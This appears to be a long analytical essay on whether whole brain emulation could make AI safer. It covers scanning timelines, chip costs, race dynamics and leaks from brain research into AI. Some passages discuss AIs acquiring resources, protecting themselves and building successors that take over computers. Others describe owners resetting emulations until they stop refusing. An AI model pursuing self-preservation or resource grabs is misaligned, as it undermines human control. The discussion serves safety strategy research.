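1. Learning the rules takes 3 to 12 months. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and the project needs at least two batches, one to work out the rules and one to check them.
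2. Testing on a mouse takes 2 to 4 months. The team scans a mouse, runs the model and compares its behaviour with that of real mice. Each failure costs weeks or months.
3. Scanning a person takes another 2 to 4 months.

The stages mostly have to happen in order, and together they take 7 to 20 months. djbinder thinks about six months might be possible if simulations replaced most of the experiments and everything worked the first time, but that over a year is more realistic. A careful team would also want to test a monkey.

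Most of the delay is physical, so more intelligence helps less than one might expect. To scan a human brain, technicians would cut it into 1.2 million cubes a millimetre across, swell them in a gel until the synapses were visible under ordinary microscopes, stain them and photograph them. Doing this in one year with the best existing version of the method would take about 900,000 microscopes. djbinder assumes that engineers could combine the method with optics 56 times faster, which exist but can't yet show enough detail to trace the wiring. The scan would then take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 workers, or robots in their place, and cost about $4 billion, compared with about $100 billion for electron microscopes. Finishing in three months would take four times as many microscopes. The process destroys the brain, so if the team later found that it had not stained for some important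 protein, it could not scan the same person again.

djbinder doubts that even a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, could find a fundamentally better method. The necessary details are about 15 nanometres across and fill the whole volume of the brain, and no known signal can carry that much information out of living tissue without damaging it. Of course, it is hard to be confident about what a superintelligence couldn't invent.

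### Twenty thousand chips for one person

Even if emulations arrived early, the computing power needed to run them would remain a separate problem. djbinder estimates it in units of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, starting from a fairly detailed model in which each neuron has five electrical compartments.

1. The program advances the brain 10,000 times per second of brain time. Each synapse needs about 8 calculations per step, so 170 trillion synapses need about 1.4 × 10^19 calculations a second.
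2. An H100 can do about 6.7 × 10^13 calculations of this kind a second, so the work needs about 200,000 chips. (The parts of the chip that make it so fast for language models are no use here.) Fetching every synapse from memory at every step would raise the number to between 400,000 and 1,000,000.
3. Nearly all that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, and a program can leave a synapse alone until a signal reaches it. This cuts the total calculation by a factor of 10 to 50. With some further savings, about 5,000 chips could do the calculations, including those for learning.
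4. The chips still have to store every synapse. With the extra data that learning requires, this comes to about 3.5 petabytes. Each chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs about 40,000 chips. If engineers could delete the weakest synapses without harming the person, the total might fall to 2 petabytes, or even 1. That gives djbinder's central estimate of 20,000 chips and low estimate of 10,000.
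5. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. The full range is $20,000 to $80,000.

Memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, so the chips have spare computing power and can run it somewhat faster than a living brain at no extra cost. At human speed, each step can take 100 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, each step can take only 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for exchanging signals with other chips. At ten times, each step can take only 10 microseconds, which isn't enough even for the calculations.

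A project with more money could divide the neurons among more chips. But at a hundred times human speed, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to make a round trip across the network. At Hanson's thousandfold speed, each step would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels 30 metres.

These are one author's rough estimates, and djbinder produced the detailed calculations with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The estimates depend most on how much biological detail an emulation needs. An emulation could cost far more if it has to track individual molecules, or less if much simpler neurons are good enough. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works after losing half its synapses, and no published benchmark measures how well the signal-driven method works across tens of thousands of chips. The speed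 limit assumes all the chips exchange signals after every step. Many signals in a real brain take a millisecond or more to arrive, so a better program might send messages less often and run faster.

Schons also estimates about 20,000 chips for a human brain, but he assumes the simplest possible neurons and expects the chips to spend most of their time moving data. By that standard, djbinder's estimate is optimistic. The largest simulation so far, at Fudan University in 2024, ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at 1/120 of human speed. Its makers guessed the wiring from a coarse brain scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, less than a third of djbinder's total. To run djbinder's number of synapses at five times human speed, a simulation would have to be 600 times faster than theirs.

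If engineers quickly made emulations far cheaper, as Hanson expected, djbinder's figures would apply only to a short early period. Better chips would also lower the cost of emulations, but they would do the same for competing AI systems.

### Fifty researchers

djbinder uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s for AI by the end of 2027. One per cent of that is a million chips, enough for 50 emulations. If all of them did AI research at five times human speed, they would supply 250 subjective researcher-years per calendar year.

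Adding 250 emulations would be a small addition to an existing field. In the previous section's productivity model, their effect depends on how much they raise total research effort. If 5,000 people were already doing the work, 250 more would raise it by 5 per cent. Shulman's hypothetical million copies at a thousand times human speed would supply a billion researcher-years in a year, four million times as many as the 250 would. Running a million emulations even at human speed would take 20 billion H100s, two hundred times the projected world supply.

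The 50 emulations would cost about $17.5 billion a year to run, or $70 million per subjective year. In djbinder's terms, an hour of an emulation's work costs between $8,000 and $40,000, depending on its speed, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. This comparison understates the cost of an emulation's work, because it counts every hour as a working hour, and an accurate copy of a person would presumably need to sleep.

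The same million chips could run between 62,500 and 125,000 copies of a current leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. If future models needed 100 chips each, the chips could run 10,000 copies, or 200 for every emulation. A copy isn't necessarily as useful as a researcher, but if emulations arrive after AGI, AI models will by then be able to do the same kind of work. An emulation would have to be more useful than 200 of them to be the better use of the hardware. Anyone in a hurry to build a more powerful AI would use the AI models.

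The old idea that emulations would suddenly provide a vast research workforce is therefore wrong about both cost and timing. A few dozen brilliant copies could still matter, as could a few dozen brilliant people, if they had an idea that everyone else had missed.

### What could put emulations first

Engineers might make emulations much cheaper to run by *distillation*, training a smaller neural network to imitate a larger system. djbinder cites an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that 10^15 calculations a second may be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. That is about 1/600 of the central estimate for an emulation, and close to what one H100 can do when it runs an ordinary neural network. If a distilled emulation fitted on one chip, 1 per cent of the 2027 supply could run a million of them, and Shulman's workforce would be much more plausible.

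However, distillation requires a working emulation to imitate, so it lowers the cost without bringing the first emulation any closer. It might also lose what made the emulation valuable. djbinder thinks a network could probably learn to reproduce a person's next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable price. Capturing how her beliefs change over years might require running the full emulation for years of subjective time to produce training data, which would be expensive and might be cruel. Because a distilled copy would be a trained imitation, its makers would also have less reason to trust that it kept her values. And distillation is unlikely to make emulations cheaper than AI designed for research, since much of what a brain does has nothing to do with research.

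Much larger funding could bring the date forward. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Funding is small too. A recent project to spread brain-mapping technology, described in The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), has less than half of what 50 emulations would cost to run for a day. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, which money can buy. djbinder agrees that spending on the scale of the AI industry, hundreds of billions of dollars a year, would change the forecast, but does not expect such spending before AGI. The field is also too small to spend even a billion dollars quickly, because training people and building laboratories takes years.

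If governments halted de novo AI development before AGI to wait for emulations, the halt would have to last until at least the late 2040s on Schons's optimistic schedule, and perhaps until the end of the century. djbinder considers a later halt, in which governments agree not to develop AGI further once it exists. Emulations might then take only a year or so, because AGI could help to make them. djbinder gives a 10 per cent chance that emulations would offer some safety benefit that couldn't be had more easily and, if they did, a 10 per cent chance that world politics would allow such a halt, which makes a 1 per cent chance of both.

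djbinder argues that funding emulation research now would do little to make emulations ready sooner if the halt came. The slowest stage is learning the rules, which hardly anyone works on and which may need AI close to AGI. An AGI could also quickly redo most of people's earlier work. Even a complete map of a mouse brain might lack the right molecular information. djbinder guesses that if AGI is five years away, everything the field does before then will save one month afterwards. An extra $100 million would be about 30 per cent of the field's spending in that time, so it would save about nine days.

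Nine days matter only if the halt happens to collapse during them. Let h be the chance per month that it collapses, T the number of months needed to make emulations, and Δ the number of months saved. The chance that the extra money makes the difference is then approximately

V = h × Δ × e^(−hT)

The money makes little difference if h is very small, because the halt lasts long enough without it, or if h is large, because the halt collapses too soon even with it. V is greatest at h = 1/T, when a halt lasts on average as long as emulations take to make. With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, the maximum is about 0.9 per cent. djbinder lowers this to 0.3 per cent because the real halt is unlikely to be so conveniently timed. If having emulations in time would reduce existential risk by 10 percentage points, multiplying that by 0.3 per cent and by the 1 per cent chance of a suitable halt gives a reduction of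 three in a million for $100 million.

Every number in that calculation is a guess, but the result depends most on when the halt begins. The money saves little time because AGI would soon overtake any progress it paid for. If the halt began before AGI, the arrival of emulations would depend on decades of ordinary neuroscience, and early funding could save years.

Either kind of halt would also free up hardware. If governments allowed emulations to use all the chips in the 2027 forecast, 5,000 emulations could run at five times human speed and do 25,000 subjective researcher-years of work each year. That would be a serious research workforce at a time when nobody had yet built the more dangerous AI.

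## Whether human-like minds would choose to build more dangerous AI

Five thousand emulations would add to the danger only if some of them worked on dangerous AI. Premise 3 is that some would, which is fairly likely to be met because it takes only one willing group with enough hardware. To prevent this, everyone able to build such an AI would have to refrain, including the people who own the emulations.

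### Reasons to hold back

A copy of a decent person starts out caring about the people that person cares about. An emulated chemist, for example, would not want an AI to kill her sister or her co-authors. She would also have selfish reasons for caution. She runs on about 20,000 chips, which a powerful AI with other goals could take. She doesn't age, so she can expect to still be around for the consequences. Even a harmless new AI might do her job more cheaply and leave her unable to pay for her chips.

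The strength of these reasons depends on how her employer runs her. If the employer deletes each copy at the end of the day, no copy lives to see the consequences, and only concern for other people or for her other copies would hold her back. If she runs at a thousand times human speed, a catastrophe ten calendar years away is ten thousand subjective years away, and few people plan that far ahead.

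*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) builds a more general argument on the worry about being displaced, applying the standard case for fearing AI to AIs themselves. The premises of that case are that a highly capable AI can have any goal, that almost any goal gives it a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, and that alignment is hard. These premises apply whether people or an AI build the new system. An AI that makes paper clips might build a more powerful AI to collect the world's steel, and the new AI might then dismantle the computers its builder runs on. If an AI cannot align its successor, it has the same reason as people not to build one.

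Salib, a law professor, explains why the first AI could fail if it tried to give the second its own goal. If the first AI wants to maximise the paper clips that it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that goal would compete with it for metal. The two could instead share a scoring rule that rewards both for the same paper clips, but training on a score doesn't reliably produce a mind that wants a high score. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in a virtual world where keys were always scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, apparently because it had learned to value keys. Similarly, a paper clip maker might come to value bending metal while its successor came to value casting it. The first AI could not write its real goal into the second, because that goal would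 be spread across billions of numbers that it couldn't interpret.

An emulation has one advantage here, because her employer can get a colleague with her values by copying her, without training anything. But a copy is no more capable than she is. If she wants to build something more capable, she has to give it her values, and she knows no better than Salib's AI how to do that. Copies can also come into conflict over goals that refer to themselves, as when two copies of a married woman each want to live with her husband. Salib adds that merely running an emulation very fast would almost certainly make it very different from the person it was copied from, since it would face different opportunities and have trouble dealing with a world that seemed to have slowed down.

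According to Salib, whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning what it builds. If it recognises the risk first, it waits until it has solved alignment, perhaps for a long time, because it must do so without becoming any cleverer. If it can improve itself first, it does so until it is clever enough to see the danger, and then stops. If it solves alignment before it notices any danger, it has no reason to stop. Salib thinks that recognising the risk is the easiest of the three and aligning a successor the hardest. He therefore predicts that, "at least if AIs have their way", progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability.

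By this reasoning, emulated people would wait, because they could recognise the risk from the start. But living people can recognise it too. Salib mentions that in May 2023 the heads of all three major AI labs signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies went on building more capable AI, and an emulation of one of those executives would presumably do the same. Salib suggests that a race may explain this behaviour, and argues from recent work in game theory that AIs could escape such races more easily than people by cooperating. That might be true of AIs designed to cooperate, but an emulation starts with a person's ability to make and keep agreements.

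### Objections to Salib

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the more usual view that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. This is true if the improved AI keeps the goal, but Salib disputes that it would.

Salib also posted a shorter version of the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, where readers objected that some improvements seem unlikely to disturb an AI's goals, such as faster processors, better tools, or extra copies that it deletes after each task. Salib agreed that some changes are safer than others, but expected the safer ones to bring smaller gains. There is still considerable danger, since an emulation could become much faster and more numerous without taking the kind of risk he describes.

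Another reader argued that the barrier stops the wrong AIs, because an AI that wants only paper clips might find its goal easy to pass on, whereas one with complicated human values would have to be more careful. Somebody else doubted that simple goals are much easier to instil. If they are, Salib's argument is strongest for human-like minds, but their caution would put them at a disadvantage against less scrupulous competitors.

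Even a cautious mind may take a risk if waiting looks worse, and people with good values often take large risks because of those values. One of Salib's readers, writing as "a human-level general intelligence", badly wanted to self-improve and would have accepted risky brain implants for a better chance of protecting loved ones and the rest of humanity.

### How careful minds could end up building it

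Rivalry can lead even a cautious group to build dangerous AI. Suppose a group of emulations rates a world with its own well-aligned AI at 1, the current world at 0.9, and a catastrophe at 0. The group thinks any AI it built now would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Building then has an expected value of 0.7, which is less than 0.9, so the group would wait if it had no rivals.

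Now add a rival that will build first with probability r if the group waits. The group thinks the rival's AI would be equally good if it worked but would have a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − r) + 0.5 × r = 0.9 − 0.4r

This falls below 0.7 once r is greater than one half. So if the group thinks its rival will probably go ahead, and that building first would stop the rival, then by its own standards it does better to build something with a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone. The rival can see the preparations and make the same calculation. Neither side has to be reckless or selfish for this to happen, and both might have preferred a reliable agreement to stop.

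Careful people could also build dangerous AI by mistake. If twenty groups each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that their design is safe, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them goes ahead. If all twenty groups consist of copies of the same person, their mistakes are likely to coincide. That might bring the figure down towards 5 per cent, but it would also leave nobody well placed to notice the mistake.

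An emulation's refusal might also make no difference. An owner could switch off an emulation who refused to work on dangerous AI, restart her from a saved copy with no memory of refusing, and ask again in different words. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, an owner who tried a thousand different explanations would almost certainly find one that worked. The owner could then copy the version that agreed as many times as needed. It would be even simpler to divide the project into pieces, since a copy that exists for an hour and solves one mathematical problem may never learn what the solution is for. An emulation's conscience is therefore little protection unless she has a legal right to refuse, can remember refusing, and knows what she is working on. Owners of a trained human-like AI could also retrain it until it stopped objecting.

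### Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov

In 2012, the forum writers Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov argued about whether the first group to have emulations would use them to rush towards AGI. They were commenting on *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, a post about a Singularity Institute workshop. Both thought people had little chance of building an aligned AI before somebody built a dangerous one. Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, because he feared it would help the builders of dangerous AI as much as anyone else.

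Dai hoped that emulation would improve the odds. Before emulation, a careful group has to solve a much harder problem than its careless competitors, so it needs far more talent and computing power to finish first. The race to emulation is fairer because everyone has to solve the same problem, and a small lead might be enough. According to Dai, a group that dominated emulation would have "no strong reason to immediately aim for AGI", even if it had started with no special interest in safety. It would already have most of what AGI could give it and could take its time deciding what to do next.

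Nesov accepted that such a group could spend thousands of subjective years on the problem, whereas people without emulations had perhaps 50 to 80 years, and at most 150. But he thought it unlikely that any one group would get so far ahead. Without that lead, research on dangerous AI speeds up too. Suppose, for illustration, that in any year of research dangerous AI is nine times as likely to appear as aligned AI, so aligned AI comes first one time in ten. If everyone's research goes a hundred times faster, both arrive sooner, but the chance that aligned AI comes first is still one in ten.

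Nesov answered the claim that the leading group would have no strong reason to hurry by saying, "No strong reason but natural stupidity." He concluded that researchers should develop enough of the theory before emulations exist to make deliberate delay respectable, so that a group able to wait would be more likely to do so.

Dai's argument is convincing for a group whose lead is secure, but a group that might lose its lead could use AGI to keep it. Nesov's doubt about dominance is also better supported now than it was in 2012. On the schedule in the previous section, AGI exists before the first emulation, so a monopoly on emulations would not be a monopoly on fast AI research.

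### Groups of copies that accept deletion

Shulman argues that competition would also shape the character of emulations, favouring *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members willingly die for the group's aims. Employers get more work out of emulations they are free to copy, delete and experiment on, so emulations that object to being deleted are at a disadvantage.

In an unregulated market, firms keep copying emulations until wages fall to the cost of running one. A group that is even modestly more productive can then outbid the others for computers, and emulations that insist on staying alive can no longer afford to run. A government might forbid this, but if economies of emulations double in size within weeks, a country that allows it could soon overwhelm one that doesn't. Shulman concludes that such groups, or superorganisms, would predominate unless some worldwide authority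 could control the competition.

Employers might have little trouble finding people willing to be copied and deleted. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard deleting a day-old copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept death for a cause, as soldiers do, especially if another copy would carry on with their plans. Employers would need only a few such people, since they could make as many copies of them as they liked.

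Shulman illustrates the danger with a war between two powers. Either can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, which would be a strong reason not to attack. Fear of death would not deter a superorganism, because it could replace the lost 90 per cent of its copies on captured hardware, much as it replaces copies every day.

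A superorganism that cares about its own future or its cause has a strong reason to avoid letting an AI seize all the computers. The attacker in Shulman's example survives and rebuilds, but such an AI would leave nobody to rebuild. The superorganism still has little reason to fear an experiment that might destroy one data centre and everyone in it, and fear of such accidents is part of what keeps human researchers careful.

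Shulman proposes regularly resetting copies who work as treaty inspectors to a tested saved state. This could also keep a whole police force loyal, and he suggests that there might be one such officer for every other resident. The method suits police officers better than researchers, because an officer can start every shift from the same saved state, but a researcher has to remember what she found out yesterday. Saving a new version of her each time she learns something would also save any change in her loyalties.

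The market Shulman describes, in which competition pushes wages down to the cost of computing, would require large numbers of cheap emulations. Fifty emulations at $40,000 an hour each would not have that effect, and most would probably work for governments or very large companies. In that early period, the owners' motives would matter much more than natural selection among the copies.

### Selecting for intelligence

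Owners might also try to make emulations more intelligent. Since nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it, the easiest method might be an evolutionary search. Owners would alter copies, test them and discard the less intelligent ones, much as an employer might select copies to raise output. This could eventually produce a mind far more capable than any person without anyone understanding how it thinks.

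The tests measure intelligence, but the changes also affect other traits. A change that makes an emulation better at solving problems might also make her colder or more single-minded, and it would still be selected. Owners could test for character too, but those tests would miss some changes. If each round had a 2 per cent chance of letting through a serious change for the worse, fifty rounds would have a 64 per cent chance of letting through at least one. A more intelligent emulation would also be better at passing character tests she should fail.

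Leaving long gaps between rounds could reduce this danger by giving each improved generation time to work out how to make the next change without altering its values. Owners could also stop after a modest gain and let the somewhat cleverer emulations look for a safer method. The tests are likely to take a lot of subjective time, because it is hard to judge whether someone is good at difficult work without letting her do some, so unmodified emulations running just as fast could keep watch. But these precautions all cause delay, and they work only if everyone able to run such a search takes them. This is an argument for strict regulation, or for a single owner of the technology.

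The people doing this work might also be less cautious than most. If early scanning is risky and destroys the brain, those who volunteer while still alive will tend to be unusually tolerant of risk. Running an evolutionary search on copies of oneself would create many damaged minds, so the emulations willing to do it would be those who weren't horrified by this. Their lack of caution might be partly offset if emulation enthusiasts continue to be unusually worried about AI safety. Scanning the preserved brains of people who had already died would avoid the selection for risk tolerance, but not the selection for willingness to create damaged minds.

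### Who controls the computers

Any agreement about how to treat emulations depends on knowing who is running them and where. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) connect the danger to computer security. Emulation seems comparatively safe if owners can effectively enforce their rights to computing time, but is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries if computing time is easy to steal. Someone who stole an emulation could make her work on anything, and could use stolen computers to run more copies of her at higher speed.

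Eckersley and Sandberg reach a similar conclusion about openness. Publishing emulation technology should make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively think that good security may be possible, so they favour open research and free software. Open methods would make it harder for one group to get far ahead, the opposite of what Dai hoped for. A monopoly is safer if the monopolist is careful. A balance of power depends less on one group's character, but it relies on defence being easier than attack.

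People may not choose to use secure computers even if they can be built. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) records Eckersley saying that engineers could build computers that were "encrypted all the way down" but in practice did not, because such systems were less convenient. Cloud companies often encrypted data while sending it, then processed it unencrypted. If an emulation ran on a cloud system that worked this way, her memories would be open to anyone who broke into it or worked for the company.

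An emulation's size would give some protection against theft at first. Copying a 2-petabyte emulation over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take nearly two days, and the thief would then need thousands of advanced chips to run it. Both the transfer and the chips would be hard to hide. If distillation shrank an emulation enough to fit on one chip, most of this protection would disappear.

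Eckersley and Sandberg also think that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more emulations would then exist at the start. Both suggestions are meant to prevent one side from suddenly gaining an advantage. They would have less effect if AGI already existed and could provide that advantage itself.

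### When restraint would last

Careful emulations can prevent dangerous AI only if they can stop the careless ones. Suppose that each group has a small chance q, per subjective year, of starting a dangerous project. If there are n independent groups and each lives through t subjective years, the chance that at least one of them starts such a project is

1 − (1 − q)^(n × t)

Suppose each group has a 0.1 per cent chance per subjective year of starting to build more dangerous AI. One group running at five times human speed experiences 50 subjective years in ten calendar years, and has about a 5 per cent chance of starting. With twenty such groups, the chance that at least one starts is 63 per cent. A single group running at a thousand times human speed experiences ten thousand subjective years in the same period and is almost certain to start, because it has far more years in which to do so,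 even though it is just as careful as the others in each one. Extra subjective time might make emulations safer, as is often claimed, but only if they use it to solve the problem or to make their restraint more reliable.

In practice q would vary. It would fall if groups could inspect one another's computers, because each would have less reason to fear that a rival was about to build. It would also fall if emulations could refuse work and report it without being deleted, and if owners had to keep unedited versions of them. Cheap emulations would raise the risk by increasing n, since many more groups could afford to run them. Secret editing and easily stolen computing power would make inspection much less useful. In those conditions, more dangerous AI could be built even if a large majority of emulations were careful.

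Restraint is probably easiest in the first few years, when an emulation needs a large data centre and only a handful of organisations can run one. Those organisations could agree on limits and check each other's compliance. The agreement would also have to cover other AI systems, because a company whose emulations all refused to build more dangerous AI could give the work to a cheaper AI model.

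## How emulation research could produce dangerous AI before any emulation exists

An agreement among the owners of emulations can't take effect until emulations exist, which on Schons's optimistic schedule will be in the late 2040s. Research towards emulation will produce results throughout the years before then, and AI developers can use them as they appear. Even without an emulation, people could use what the research reveals about the brain to build dangerous AI sooner than they otherwise could have.

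### What the two fields share

Emulation needs powerful computers, detailed images of brain tissue and good computational neuroscience, the mathematical study of how neurons process signals and learn. Brain-inspired AI can use all three.

Chips designed specially for emulation might count as a leak from emulation research, but ordinary improvements in chips hardly do, because they help every kind of AI. An emulation needs a great deal of memory close to its processors, and nearly all its synapses are idle at any moment. An AI that borrowed the brain's way of signalling would have similar needs. According to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026), the brain runs on roughly 20 watts partly because its cells signal sparsely, only when something happens, and because it keeps memory and computation in the same place. The research roadmap *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026)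 includes this sparse signalling among the principles that AI could take from neuroscience, along with learning on several timescales at once, which is the part of neuroscience that emulation most lacks.

Wiring maps are the clearest example of emulation research leaking into AI research, because their makers publish them. According to *Bridging Brains and AI*, the NIH BRAIN Initiative's account of a workshop, researchers already use FlyWire, a public map of a fruit fly's brain, to study brain-like computing. AI companies also help make the maps. Google worked on the male fruit fly map that came out in September 2026 (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*).

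By October, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, had built an artificial network using the connections in a public map of the male fly's wiring, and trained only the strength of each connection. The network got about 93 per cent of new addition problems right. Control networks, in which each neuron had the same number of connections but to different neurons, got 68 per cent. On a test of matching descriptions to scenes, with a vocabulary of 100 words, the fly network scored 62 per cent and the controls 44 per cent. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) reports a similar advantage over randomised wiring in recognising colours and shapes and judging numbers. Li, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer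 Vision*, based image-recognition software on the fly's visual circuits and applied it to human brain scans, among other things.

So the fly's wiring contains something useful that AI researchers can pick up within weeks, but this doesn't show that it makes AI more capable. Cho and colleagues compared their network with shuffled fly brains on addition, which a pocket calculator does better than either. *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) 
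describes a chess program built around the wiring of a fly larva and trained on only 10,000 games. It chose moves with 60 per cent accuracy, nearly ten times as high as any of the transformers (the design behind today's language models) it was compared with. But transformers usually learn from far more data than that, so the result suggests that the larva's wiring may help with learning from few examples, not that a larger network of this kind would overtake the leading AI systems.

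### Bostrom's objection to brain-inspired AI

Bostrom expected emulation research to spill over into AI because AI developers can copy the brain much less exactly than people building an emulation. He explained in The Conversation that programmers might learn enough of the brain's basic principles to use them in a computer "without undue worry" about the messy biological details.

Bostrom preferred a mathematical approach to AI, in which programmers work out the principles themselves. He compared programmers who copy the brain to a student who copies a classmate's exam answers, because both need less understanding than they would if they solved the problems themselves. He objected to methods that search blindly through huge numbers of designs for the same reason. He wanted the developers of the first human-level AI to be able to prove theorems about how it would behave as it became more intelligent.

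In 2014 this was a good reason to prefer mathematics to brain-inspired AI. The alternative to brain-inspired AI is now mostly language models, whose developers can't prove such theorems either. So a spillover from neuroscience would replace one poorly understood kind of AI with another, or combine the two. The spillover would still be bad if the new kind was more capable or arrived before people were ready for it.

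### Why partial emulations are dangerous

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives a much longer version of the argument in the 2026 forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. He counts as emulation research anything that helps people reproduce in a computer the structures that make human brains intelligent, whether or not they hope to copy a person. Ordinary neuroscience, he thinks, is fairly unlikely to do this any time soon. (He adds that he is nowhere near an expert in neuroscience and formed most of these opinions recently.)

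Some parts of the brain are much easier to reproduce than others. Researchers can reach the surface of a living brain more easily than its depths, study common cells sooner than rare ones, and model changes that take milliseconds before they can model those that take days. Partial emulations will therefore come first, unless nearly all the work goes into a scanner that produces no results until it produces all of them at once. Benson-Tilsen considers that exception conceivable but very unlikely, and the unfinished models of worms and flies support his view.

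An AI developer needs far less from the brain than someone building an emulation, who has to reproduce everything that makes a person both capable and humane. The developer only needs a component that does something better than existing AI, and can train the rest. One reader suggested that a careful project could begin with flies and mice, since an emulated mouse would never get out of control however long it ran. Benson-Tilsen replied that while the project was working its way up to humans, someone else could build and train a much larger version of the mouse's cortex. The result might be very intelligent, and there would be no particular reason to expect it to care about people.

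Emulation projects might do some of this training themselves. Zanichelli and colleagues think that researchers will probably never record every neuron in a living human brain, so a project has to fill in what it can't measure. One method is to adjust the unknown parts of the model until it performs well. Benson-Tilsen objects that this makes an emulation more capable without making it much more human. Many different learning rules might let an emulated chemist pass the same tests, but only a few would change her opinions over the years as the original chemist's brain would have. He imagines an emulation that behaves like a person for thirty seconds and then gradually becomes something else. Anyone who built such an emulation would also have shown AI developers how to turn part of a brain into a useful machine.

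A project could try to keep its work secret until it had emulated a complete person. Benson-Tilsen doubts that this is practical for such a large project lasting many years. Staff leave and take what they know with them, and others can solve a problem more easily once they hear that somebody has solved it. AI companies are also better placed than neuroscientists to find uses for whatever leaks.

### Harm until the research nearly succeeds

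If all this is right, emulation research does more and more harm until somebody finishes a faithful human emulation, who could then help to prevent dangerous AI. Let H be the increase in existential risk from the partial results, B the reduction from a finished emulation, and p the chance of finishing in time. The partial results leak whether or not the project finishes, so the research reduces risk overall only if

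p × B > H

Suppose B is 20 percentage points and H is 1 percentage point. Then the research is a good bet only if p is more than 5 per cent, which looks too optimistic if AGI is five to ten years away and human emulations are decades away. If H is only 0.01 percentage points, p has to be more than 0.05 per cent, and the research might be a good bet. The argument therefore depends on H being substantial as well as p being small.

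The history of AI offers little evidence that H is large. Benson-Tilsen's impression is that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, and he thinks this is because neuroscience has not yet advanced far enough to offer much of use. This could well be true, but it means that his case rests on what he expects from future discoveries, and past ones cannot confirm or refute it.

The reader who had suggested starting with mice also thought the leak didn't matter, because AI companies are improving their systems quickly without any help from the brain, and if governments banned AI research, nobody would be able to use the leaked ideas. Benson-Tilsen answered that the leak would do damage precisely during a ban. Inspectors can find a large training run, but they can't easily find a few people working on new algorithms with small computers, and legal emulation research would keep supplying those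 people with ideas. Research meant to speed up emulation could therefore undermine a plan to halt AI development until emulations exist.

### Copying the brain without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding it, which might avoid the problem because they would discover no principles that could leak. In the extreme case, they would record the position of every atom in a brain, simulate them all, and quietly abandon the project if it didn't work. Benson-Tilsen grants that such a plan is coherent but doesn't believe a real project could stick to it. People who argue that emulation is feasible nearly always propose some simplification, and engineers have to understand part of the brain to know what they can leave out. Besides, anyone who can emulate a whole brain can also emulate a small piece of cortex.

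Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, thinks copying a brain without understanding it would take an impractical amount of computing power. He says the fastest modern computer can't run even the 1972 video game Pong at normal speed if it simulates the individual transistors in a chip. djbinder's estimate that an emulation would need 20,000 chips suggests that copying neurons, at least, would be possible, though it would take a lot of computing power. However, the estimate assumes that somebody has already worked out how synapses change as a person learns, which is one of the things an AI developer would most like to know.

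The engineers could copy only the brain's fast electrical signals and leave out learning. That would keep the most valuable part of the brain's design from leaking, but the emulated person could not form new memories or develop new ideas. Benson-Tilsen guesses that an emulation that works like a human mind for only a minute would be about as useful as a current language model.

The reader who thought the leak was irrelevant made a better argument for copying. AI developers can look up every number inside a language model but still understand very little of how it works. A complete record of a brain might be just as hard to understand. If so, researchers are unlikely to work out the brain's algorithms from a scan. But they could still enlarge and retrain a copied piece of cortex, because that takes no more understanding than training a language model.

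### Byrnes on wiring maps

Byrnes agrees that a project to create true human emulations would probably do harm. He makes an exception for *connectomics*, the mapping of neurons and their connections, which he defended in the 2023 essay *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*. He thinks that the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which is what AI developers would want, and that innate drives such as loneliness and compassion come from a few thousand other groups of neurons, which he calls the Steering Subsystem.

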